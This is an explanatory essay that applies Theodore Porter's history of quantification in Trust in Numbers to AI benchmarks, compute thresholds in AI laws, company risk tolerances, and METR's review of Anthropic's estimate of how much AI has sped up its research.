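# Porter's Trust in Numbers and the use of metrics to govern AI

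## What does Trust in Numbers argue, and on what evidence?

Theodore M. Porter's *Trust in Numbers: The Pursuit of Objectivity in Science and Public Life* (1995) is a history of quantification, the practice of producing numbers and using them to describe, compare or decide. Porter taught the history of science at the University of California, Los Angeles. The book won the Ludwik Fleck Prize in 1997 and had drawn more than 40 reviews by 1999, when Hagendijk surveyed its reception. Most of its cases concern things like dams, insurance and bookkeeping. The book bears on artificial intelligence because it offers an account of why institutions govern by numbers, and governments and AI companies have also begun to govern by test scores and numerical thresholds.

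Porter asks why numbers have so much authority in public life. He proposes starting with why people count things in business, government and social research, then asking what we can learn from those reasons about physics or medicine. This reverses the usual explanation, which is that administrators and social scientists copied measurement from physics because it had worked there.

There is decent evidence that imitation can't be the full explanation. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, an article that condenses much of the book, Porter (1996) points out that the formal rules of statistical inference caught on in the social and biological sciences before they reached physics. Within psychology, one of the earliest adopters was parapsychology, whose researchers needed any sign of objectivity they could get because their claims were so suspect. In medicine, the methods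 spread through the testing of treatments, where American regulators wanted some control over drug companies. Physicists seem to need such rules less. According to the account of the book's last chapter in *In Numbers We Trust* (Ravetz, 1997), high-energy physicists rely heavily on their personal assessment of one another's work. If rule-bound calculation were simply what made a science successful, one would expect physicists to have adopted these rules first and to rely on them most.

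Porter argues that institutions turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders do not trust their judgement. In *Ted's Numbers*, a volume for Porter's retirement, Wise, Morgan and colleagues call this thesis thoroughly counterintuitive because it traces the appeal of numbers to the weakness of state bureaucracies rather than their strength.

### Distance, rules and discretion

Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because numbers let people communicate and settle disputes when they lack personal knowledge of, or trust in, one another. In *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, Livingstone recounts the book's example of grain markets in eighteenth-century Europe, which used local measures, and where a region might regard its own bushel as a symbol of its liberty. Local measures worked among neighbours but were much less use to a distant buyer, and it took the power of states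 to impose common ones. Porter writes on his university page that effective quantification always involves administration as well as discovery.

The second term, mechanical objectivity, means objectivity in the sense of following explicit rules that leave little room for personal judgement. Following such rules gives some assurance that the person doing a calculation has not manipulated it, but the result can still be wrong.

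The alternative to fixed rules is discretion, the accepted right of an expert or official to decide by judgement. Porter uses income tax to show why discretion is often unavailable. A body of wise accountants could tell each citizen what to pay, and might even do a better job than the tax code. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Governments therefore use a detailed code, and a profession earns part of its living by stretching the loopholes.

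Some of this is attractive on democratic grounds. Porter told Florin in *the greatest number* that rule-bound rigour "enforces a kind of equality", because nobody gets special treatment. He gave the example of welfare officials who hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may well favour people near to them, and an applicant they see as different will do badly even without any ill will.

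### The Army engineers

Porter's most detailed case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which was in charge of federal navigation and flood-control works. Cost-benefit analysis expresses a project's benefits and costs in money and compares the totals. Its modern form developed in agencies like the Corps. Porter (2007) emphasises in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* that engineers practised it before economists took it up.

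The idea that public works should return more than they cost goes back at least to the seventeenth century, but for a long time nobody had to apply it strictly. According to the book's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' figures on its authority alone. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study all the major US river basins, and its reports included some figures for benefits and costs. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required the Corps to find a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one before Congress could authorise a flood-control project. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's description of the act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". He meant patronage, since members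 of the committees that oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not check the arithmetic closely.

Porter says the act caused no abrupt change. It became more important because Depression-era laws also greatly increased spending on water projects, which made them more worth opposing, and opponents could now attack a project by disputing its benefit-cost ratio. Utility companies, which disliked public dams that generated power, argued that the Corps had exaggerated the benefits by neglecting how electricity use varies over the day. The railways, which competed with canals and waterways, argued that sheltered bureaucrats did not understand shippers' needs. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings that had previously been cosy, and made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes,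 but having to justify its interest rate to hostile listeners every year gave the Corps a reason to want a rule it could cite.

Conflict between agencies did more to force the issue. In principle, the Corps handled navigation and flood control, while the Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, built irrigation dams in the arid West. The two missions overlapped on the Kings River in California, where both agencies wanted to build the same large dam at Pine Flat. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to decide which agency got it. Each agency measured benefits its own way, and Porter writes that the methods inevitably led to contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade.

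The legal record complicates this story a little. In *United States of America v. Tulare Lake Canal Company*, a later federal appeals case about the dam's water, Judge Browning (1976) found that the two agencies' 1940 reports were rather similar. Both recommended a dam and predicted that its flood-control and irrigation benefits would be about equal. The agencies disagreed about who should build and run it and how the water users should repay the irrigation costs. Roosevelt nonetheless called the project "dominantly an irrigation undertaking". The landowners later adopted his test of the dominant purpose but argued that this purpose was flood control.

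The label mattered to them because reclamation law barred the delivery of project water to any holding above 160 acres unless the owner agreed to sell the excess at a price that excluded the value the project had added. In the Tulare Lake Basin, where opposition was strongest, the holdings above that limit averaged 2,600 acres. At the first hearings local users had worried more about their existing water rights, but by 1944 the acreage limit was at the centre of the conflict. That year Congress gave the dam to the Corps but put the irrigation water under reclamation law, including the acreage limit.

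Porter and Browning can both be right. When two kinds of benefit are about equal, small choices of method determine which one predominates, and each side had a strong incentive to make those choices in its own favour. But the court's account makes it seem unlikely that incompatible calculations started the quarrel. The parties wanted control of land and water, and the official test required them to argue about it in terms of benefits.

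The fight over Pine Flat did neither agency much good. A speaker in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history volume *Water Resources People and Issues* cites it as an example of the "great abuses" of federal programmes. To avoid more such fights, the agencies had to move towards uniform methods, supervised by the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts, and recruit academic economists to apply them. They lost autonomy as a result. Porter concludes, in a passage Livingstone quotes, that cost-benefit analysis became a universal standard because of "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust", and that the megalomania of experts had little to do with it.

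### What a uniform rule leaves open

A rule that demands a ratio above one sounds as though it leaves nothing to decide. An invented dam shows otherwise. Suppose it costs $100 million, all spent at the start, and yields benefits worth $4 million a year for 50 years. The plain total is $200 million, but analysts count a dollar in the future for less than a dollar today, and the discount rate is the yearly percentage that fixes how much less. At a discount rate *r*, the benefits are worth today, in millions of dollars:

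4 × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−50] / *r*

At a rate of 2.5% this comes to about $113 million, so the ratio is 1.13 and the dam passes. At 4% it comes to about $86 million, so the ratio is 0.86 and the dam fails. The break-even rate is a little above 3.1%. Only the rate differs between the two calculations, so whoever picks it in effect decides whether to build the dam. There are other ways to get the desired answer. At 4%, an analyst could bring the ratio back up to one by finding another $655,000 or so of yearly benefits, perhaps by counting a category that earlier studies had left out.

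The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* describes the assumptions behind the Corps's analyses as central to decisions about which federal water projects get built. The service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate* notes that large projects involve trade-offs between current and future generations. The choice of discount rate settles much of that trade-off, since a higher rate gives less weight to later benefits and costs.

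Porter says that accountants' apparently routine computation conceals many "surreptitious acts of judgment". He does not conclude that the rules are a sham, since he holds that rule-following is always a matter of degree. An economist who can choose between rates of 2.5% and 4% has some freedom, but has much less if the same rate must be used for every dam in the country. Anyone who catches the economist using a different rate for a favoured project can then make a damaging criticism.

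### Experts who kept their discretion

Plenty of experts face suspicion without ending up bound by rules, and Porter's comparisons between professions try to explain the difference.

Actuaries in Victorian Britain, who calculated risks for insurers, deflected government pressure for standardised accounts, according to Ravetz. The pressure followed serious insurance scandals, notorious enough to appear in Dickens. The actuaries and accountants replied that their skill and judgement protected the public better than explicit standards would, and that too much openness might cause needless alarm. They proposed to handle regulation through informal, private understandings.

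French state engineers also came under pressure to turn their judgement into rules that anyone could apply. According to Hagendijk's summary, Porter argues that they resisted successfully because they were organised as a professional elite firmly integrated into a centralised state. They still did quantitative work, such as pricing public works, and debated how to estimate road traffic. So a profession can calculate a great deal and keep its discretion, provided it also keeps the right to interpret the results.

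American accountants lost that right. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued, much as the British had, that figures alone mislead and that accountancy is an art of interpretation. Regulators feared that without standard categories, investors would lose confidence in company accounts. The profession set up its own standards board because otherwise the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market, would have dictated the standards.

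Read strictly, Porter's explanation is circular in the case of the accountants. He suggests defining an elite as those entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest, then treats the accountants' deference to routine as a sign that they lacked elite status. This uses their loss of discretion to explain itself. The French case is stronger, because one can establish the engineers' place in the state without looking at how they calculated. Any new application of Porter likewise needs evidence of how strong or weak the experts were that is independent of their having adopted a number.

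### Four claims to check

Porter's thesis is easier to test on new cases when broken into parts. One way to divide it follows, with a note on how well the Corps fits each part.

1. Outsiders' distrust comes before the number. The Corps fits only if "the number" means a number produced by a standard method. It was estimating benefits while people still took its word, and the 1936 requirement came before the bitterest fights, which date from about 1940. Distrust explains the uniform rules much better than it explains the first estimates.
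2. Experts accept the number under pressure, when they would rather have relied on judgement. The fit is good here. The Corps moved to uniform methods after the railways, the utilities and a rival agency had made its discretion hard to defend.
3. The rule then constrains the experts, because opponents can hold inconsistencies against them. There is good evidence that the rule changed how the Corps had to argue. The evidence that it changed what got built is thinner, given that the opponents won few battles and that Congress settled Pine Flat by political compromise.
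4. Judgement survives in the choice of categories and assumptions. Discount rates show this, and so does the argument over whether Pine Flat was for irrigation or for flood control.

A case could fit only some of these claims. If an agency adopted a number nobody had demanded, because it was cheap or because the staff found it useful, the first two claims would fail even if the fourth held. Porter allows for such cases. He says distrust is not needed to explain why accountants use numbers at all, since "where there is money there are bound to be numbers". He wants to explain why accounting came to consist almost entirely of numbers.

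### Objections

Hagendijk reports that many reviewers liked the book and some despised it. The historian Paul Forman made one of the harsher charges, accusing it of hostility to truth. The charge is understandable, because Porter spends most of his time on why people believed numbers and little on whether the numbers were right. But the book does say that nature limits what scientists can claim. In a passage that Livingstone quotes, Porter writes that people with interests make science "but they cannot make it however they choose". The 1996 article likewise denies that modern methods of quantification are "evil or false". Explaining why an agency adopted a ratio doesn't imply that the ratio is a bad one. A fairer complaint is that Porter gives little help to someone who needs to know whether to rely on a particular number. Ravetz, who admired the book, wanted a debate on that question. He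 worried about calculations whose authors hide the uncertainty in the inputs, and cited those behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme of the 1980s.

Ravetz also cautions against nostalgia for discretion. The closed, informal British style of regulation that the actuaries defended persisted into the 1990s, and he blames it in part for the "mad cow" epidemic, when a complacent government failed even to create a database of affected cattle and herds. His example is evidence against reading the book as a case for leaving experts alone, though not against Porter's explanation of where rules come from. Livingstone has the opposite fear, that people who mechanise judgement and attend only to what they can measure end up suppressing human agency. Porter, at least in the interview with Florin, takes a position between the two. He thinks that rules protect people from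 favouritism and that some professional discretion should temper them.

Porter has also had to revise some of his own evidence. The 1996 article presents Karl Pearson, the founder of modern mathematical statistics, as a philosopher of self-denial who thought scientific method meant eliminating the self from judgement. After writing Pearson's biography, Porter told Florin that he had not previously realised how much Pearson insisted on individuality in everything he did, including his number tables, and that to Pearson there was "nothing automatic about statistics". This seems to weaken the thesis only slightly, because it depends more on the American social scientists who took up Pearson's methods. They did want something close to a mechanical procedure, because the public gave little weight to their personal judgement.

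A more general problem is that somebody distrusts almost every public body, so a historian who looks for suspicion around a number will nearly always find it, and finding it proves little. Porter's best reply is his comparative cases. Victorian actuaries also faced suspicion but kept their discretion, so the thesis must be that distrust leads to binding rules when the experts are also too weak to resist. This version can be tested. It would be doubtful if strong and trusted experts regularly bound themselves to numerical rules without being pushed, or if the pressure turned out to have arrived after the rule was in place. Checking this requires dates and some record of who demanded the number and who resisted it.

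## Did AI benchmarks arise from distrust?

Speech recognition and machine translation, two of the older branches of AI, have a usable record of who demanded scores and who objected to them. Most of it comes from the linguist Mark Liberman. This record matters for benchmarks in general because the way of working that developed in those fields later spread through machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules.

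### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician Donoho describes the classic arrangement, called the common task framework. Every competitor gets the same public training data, in which each example comes with its correct answer, and builds a program that predicts the answers for new examples. A referee runs the programs on test examples that the competitors have never seen, and a computer calculates the scores used to rank them.

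The referee holds the test examples back because a program could otherwise do well by memorising the answers. A computer must also be able to apply the scoring rule. In speech recognition the usual rule is the word error rate, which doesn't require anyone to judge how good the transcript is. It adds up the words a program got wrong, left out or inserted and divides by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says ten words and the program mishears one and drops another, the rate is 20%.

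Many current benchmarks for language models consist only of questions and a scoring rule, without shared training data. Each company chooses its own training data, which makes it harder to be sure that a model was not trained on the questions.

### Pierce's letter and the common task

The most direct application of Porter to machine learning is Campolo's *State-of-the-Art* (2025), a short commentary that offers hypotheses for others to develop. Drawing on Porter's account of the Army Corps of Engineers, Campolo argues that benchmarks, like the Corps's cost-benefit analysis, came out of institutional weakness and distrust. His main evidence is "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter in an acoustics journal by John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs.

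Pierce's criticism was dangerous to the field because he had supervised the team that developed the transistor and, in 1966, had chaired a committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman 2010), an obituary of a speech researcher at IBM, quotes his letter at length. Pierce wrote that most people in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and won their funding through glamour and deceit. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", because they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from the failure.

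Liberman says the letter had a devastating effect, and Furui (2015) supports this, at least for Bell Labs. Furui's *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, reports that the letter led the laboratory to stop its speech recognition research. Work resumed some years later, and Furui credits the restart to Itakura, a researcher whom the Japanese telephone company NTT had sent to the laboratory.

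According to Liberman's *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015), some funding continued after the letter. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for a speech project from 1972 to 1975, but people regarded that project as a failure too, and DARPA cut it off. By Liberman's account, the US then funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation until 1986. In 1985 Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, worked out a way to start again. The federal standards agency, now called NIST, would act as a neutral referee and score every team on shared data. The teams would also have to reveal their methods to DARPA and to one another. Liberman presents both rules as answers to Pierce, with the scores guarding against glamour and deceit and the disclosure ensuring that people learned something.

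For DARPA, distrust clearly came before measurement. The case also avoids the circularity in Porter's account of the accountants, because the field's loss of funding is evidence of its weakness that doesn't depend on its later devotion to scores. But for about a decade, funders who doubted the field stopped funding it without asking for numbers. Scores were introduced when somebody wanted to resume funding and had to defend the decision to sceptical colleagues. Similarly, the Corps's ratios were seriously challenged only once Congress was spending heavily on dams. Distrust may lead to measurement mainly where people also strongly want to go ahead.

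A bigger problem for Campolo is that DARPA did not invent the method. Jelinek began work on speech recognition at IBM in 1972, and according to Liberman, his group there already compared algorithms using stable training and test sets and automatic scores. This was IBM's own project, and Liberman mentions no outside sceptic who made the group measure its results. He calls the approach a way out of "Pierce's trap", but that describes its effect. Jelinek may have adopted it simply because anyone who builds statistical models needs data to fit them and a test of how well they predict. His group also wanted to save money by sharing the cost of dictionaries and collections of translated text, and Liberman traces part of DARPA's programme to that effort.

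Distrust therefore explains why a funder made scoring compulsory much better than it explains why anyone began scoring. It also explains the Corps's later uniform rules better than its early estimates. Campolo dates the framework's conventions to the 1970s without distinguishing IBM's practice from DARPA's requirement.

More independent sources would help. Donoho tells the same story, but says he is following Liberman closely. He also links Pierce's phrase about glamour and deceit to machine translation, whereas in Liberman's quotations it comes from the letter about speech.

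Porter's claim that experts accept numbers under pressure, when they would rather rely on judgement, fits the early years well. Researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but they took part because the funding depended on it. Some sceptics who shared Pierce's view were not won over at the start, and said, in Liberman's paraphrase, that you can't turn water into gasoline whatever you measure.

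### Why people kept scoring

Liberman says that researchers who had resented two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. He compares the work to a gambling game and calls the cycle of training and testing "addictive". Many groups joined the evaluations without funding. Campolo also reports this reversal, and treats it as a case of outside discipline becoming a source of motivation.

The simplest explanation is that quick feedback is useful to engineers, who would want it even if everyone trusted them completely. In Liberman's experience, progress in these fields usually comes from many small improvements, and a gain of 1% is cause for celebration. Detecting gains that small takes a lot of scoring. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 20% of words wrong and a new version gets 19% wrong. On a test of 1,000 words, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.3 percentage points,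 if we treat the errors as independent, so it could easily hide the improvement. On 50,000 words the figure is about 0.2 points, small enough for the improvement to show. A computer can score 50,000 words every time someone changes a line of code, which a panel of listeners can't do.

Another explanation is the need to compare many systems that nobody has time to examine. Campolo notes that by the 1960s computer buyers wanted standard benchmark problems, often timed jobs similar to their own work, to help them choose between a growing number of expensive machines. They used the results mainly to justify the purchase. These benchmarks came before Pierce's letter, and the people who built the computers were not a discredited profession. Research fields later grew large enough to have the same problem. Liberman looked at 34 presentations from a 1983 conference on language processing and found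 that none used a published data set or a formal metric. At a larger conference in 2010, all 274 used published data and published evaluation methods. The comparison is rough because the conferences were different, but that difference is unlikely to explain a change from none to all.

Explaining benchmarks by the need to compare many machines only partly conflicts with Porter's account. A buyer choosing among twenty unfamiliar machines needs what Porter calls a "technology of distance" even if nobody is lying. Benchmarks fit that phrase better than they fit his narrower thesis that weak experts adopt numbers under pressure from hostile outsiders.

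Companies also use benchmarks for marketing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes benchmarks as deeply embedded in how companies attract customers and investors. It cites Orr and Kang (2024), who call benchmarks a "technological spectacle" for selling models and describe AI research as increasingly a "sport". It also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Spending that much suggests that OpenAI would not have preferred to rely on its reputation.

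Distrust may still explain why companies advertise with benchmark scores, since a customer who believed whatever a company said would not need a score. But the company decides which scores to publish, whereas the Corps had to answer its opponents and DARPA's teams had a neutral referee. The check is now often much weaker, because a rule constrains people less when they apply it to themselves and nobody else can repeat the calculation. Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in one study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and at most ten involved repeated runs or a report of statistical significance.

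The motives have probably changed over time. Distrust seems to explain DARPA's decision in the 1980s better than it explains a researcher's hourly test run. Company announcements are harder to classify, since a company can be motivated both by a wish to sell and by customers' doubts.

### Where judgement survives

Porter's claim that rules don't eliminate judgement fits AI benchmarks well, whatever the reasons for adopting them. Someone has to choose the tasks, decide how to combine the results and say what the total means.

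Eriksson and colleagues give the fullest catalogue of problems with benchmarks. Starting from a well-known critique and following citations outward, they found about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the limitations of benchmarks. More than half of these dated from 2023 or later. The reviewers sorted the complaints into nine groups, ranging from poor documentation of data to commercial incentives and the difficulty of foreseeing what a model might do. Because they searched for criticism and left out most papers that introduce new benchmarks, their review is good evidence of which kinds of fault exist but not of how common each one is.

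A comparison of medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI found that most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and that no benchmark existed for the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently. A benchmark can also become a standard by accident. Benchmarks often appear alongside a new model, and if the model becomes popular, other researchers cite and reuse its benchmark, which can then become a standard even though its developers never intended that.

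The next choice is how to combine the scores from different tasks. GLUE, a well-known benchmark for language understanding, reports an unweighted average across its nine tasks, which Campolo calls somewhat arbitrary. A hypothetical example with two tasks shows how much can depend on this choice.

| | Summarising reports | Checking sums | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
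| Model B | 70 | 78 | 74 |

With equal weights, Model A scores one point higher than Model B. If *w* is the weight on checking sums and the rest goes to summaries, Model A's total is 90 − 30*w* and Model B's is 70 + 8*w*. The two are level when *w* is about 0.53, and at a weight of 0.6 Model B leads by 74.8 to 72. A newspaper and an accounting firm could reasonably choose different weights and therefore rank the models differently.

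The designer can get the same result without changing the weights. If the benchmark includes a second test of checking sums, and each model scores the same on it as on the first, then arithmetic makes up two-thirds of the plain average and Model B wins by 75.3 to 70. Choosing the tasks therefore also sets the weights, much as an analyst could determine whether a dam passed by picking the discount rate. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the theoretical basis for combining unlike attributes of AI systems, or even ordering them, can be tenuous. In the example, nothing establishes that a point for summaries is worth the same as a point for sums. Campolo replies on behalf of practitioners that a single number is useful because it leaves things out, and so gives a whole field one target to work on.

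Even on a sensible task, a good score may not reflect the ability the task is meant to test. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance dropped by more than 20% when researchers removed the images that showed drains. They also cite a finding that scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one.

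Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't currently be the sole or main source of the assurances that policymakers want. They want standardised methods for deciding which benchmarks to trust, rather than a return to expert discretion.

People who can talk to one another seem to rely less on scores. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), which draws on Porter, reports six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large American e-commerce company, where Passi worked as a data scientist. One team was building models to predict which customers would cancel a service. In the better model, only about 30% of the customers it flagged went on to leave. A business analyst who had hoped for 80% or 90% said that this shattered his expectations. In response, the data scientists played down the accuracy figure and handed over a list of customers ranked by risk. Within minutes of meeting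 the team, the analysts called the results useful, because the factors that the models weighted most heavily matched what they already believed about their customers. Performance metrics came up once in the hour-long meeting.

This episode involved internal scores at one company, before the current generation of language models. It still fits Porter's idea of distance fairly well, because the analysts could question the people who had built the models and trusted those conversations more than the percentage. It isn't clear that they were right to, since a model whose output matches what people already think may be repeating their mistakes.

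## Why do AI laws and company policies use numerical thresholds and tests?

Lawmakers who want special rules for the most powerful AI models have to say which models they mean, ideally before anyone knows what a new model can do. If a law said only "highly capable models", companies and officials could argue over every case. The European Union, California and New York instead set legal thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP.

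### Who the laws cover

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model can fall into this class because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold mainly determines whether the company or the European Commission has to argue for its position. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on factors such as its number of users and benchmark results, and can amend the threshold as technology changes.

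California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and has no comparable procedure for rebutting it. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two tests. New York's legislature first passed a version based on how much a company had spent on computing, and the state later amended it to match California's law.

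Compute is convenient because a company can estimate it before training starts. The usual formula is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often parts of words. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, although presumably nobody thinks the extra tokens make a safe model dangerous.

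The answer also depends on which compute is counted. The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The EU Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If these add 12% to the compute of the 15-trillion-token model, its total rises to about 1.01 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. This is a small example of Porter's claim that choosing categories still involves judgement.

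A more serious worry is that compute may be a poor guide to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. The legal totals could be higher, depending on what McCandlish counted, because California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even so, a threshold meant to cover the most advanced models may now miss some of them, and lowering it would cover more models that nobody is worried about. California law provides for this problem by requiring the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting in 2027, on whether to update the definitions.

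Once a law covers a company, numbers matter much less. The EU requires the company to evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but sets no score that the model has to reach. Under the code of practice that many companies use to show compliance, each company is expected to define its own levels of risk, justify which it considers acceptable and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they have chosen, and to follow it. Its law defines a catastrophic risk partly in numbers, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but doesn't set a limit on how likely such an incident can be.

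The AI thresholds limit discretion over whom to regulate but leave most of the discretion over what counts as safe intact. The Flood Control Act of 1936, by contrast, set the ratio of benefits to costs that an Army Corps of Engineers dam had to achieve. Porter's account therefore fits the AI laws only in part. Distrust of AI companies helps to explain why the laws impose duties at all, but a simpler explanation for the thresholds is that companies need to know whether a law applies to them. The revenue test is the clearest example. A company's revenue indicates very little about how dangerous its model is, but the test spares start-ups the paperwork.

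### How much risk is acceptable

If the law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, companies could set their own. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published scores for how fully five companies' safety policies met a long list of criteria. Some of the criteria distinguish between verbal and numerical statements in a company's policy.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
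|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes tolerable risk at least in words | 25% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| States tolerable risk as severity times probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Describes warning thresholds at least in words | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| States warning thresholds in numbers | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| States thresholds for deployment safeguards in numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

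The percentages are assessors' judgements, so a gap between 10% and 25% doesn't mean much, but the zeros are more informative. Four of the five companies scored zero for stating a fully numerical risk tolerance, although three of those four did well at describing the warning signs they would look for. A company can easily publish a number if little in its procedures depends on it. xAI scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 57% overall, but lowest on turning it into working thresholds and safeguards, with 18% against 36% to 47% for the others.

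Suppose a company says it will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives 0.1 expected deaths a year. Outsiders can ask why the company chose that figure, compare it with the risk society accepts from dams or chemical plants, and object if the company later releases a model whose estimated risk is higher. If the company had only promised to keep risks "acceptable", they would have no figure to question or compare.

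The actual risk is hard to estimate. Aircraft engineers can use tests and long service records to estimate how often a part fails, but nobody has such a record for AI systems that help to start a pandemic. One honest analyst might put the yearly chance of the accident at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. The expected deaths would then be 1 or 0.01, which are on opposite sides of the company's limit. Multiplying the chance of the accident by the number of deaths also treats it as no worse than a one-in-ten chance of a single death, which many people would dispute.

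These objections are much stronger reasons to distrust the estimates than to avoid stating a tolerance. A company can say how much danger it would accept without knowing how dangerous its model is. How much to accept is largely a question of values, and the people who would bear the risk have a claim to be consulted. All five companies scored 0% on consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators when they set their tolerance.

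### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because very fast progress could outrun the work of making models safe. This threshold had a serious test in August 2026, when the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version of the same report, the company was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible.

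The outsiders who read the private version worked for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

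METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The main measure, an index combining many benchmark results, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It is unclear from these figures whether the speed-up has passed two, because two is well inside the range.

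Readers also can't redo the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. This safeguard is useful, but the public still has to rely on METR's competence and honesty, the kind of personal trust that Porter's "technology of distance" is supposed to make unnecessary.

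METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, saying that it did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied on a survey of model use, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

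The disagreement over the August report was about a very small difference. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". When an estimate is that close to the threshold, nobody can tell from the figures which side of it the company is on. Somebody has to judge which indicator to trust and how much room to leave for error, and in August Anthropic made that judgement about itself.

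In Porter's terms, Anthropic looks more like the Victorian actuaries than the Corps, because it decides for itself what the number means and handles much of the scrutiny in private. Unlike the actuaries, however, it invited in a critic who was free to publish disagreements.

### Tests that borrow the authority of standards

Anthropic could decide how to interpret its own threshold partly because no outside body had agreed on a way to measure it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that this is true of AI governance in general, and that talk of "standards" hides it.

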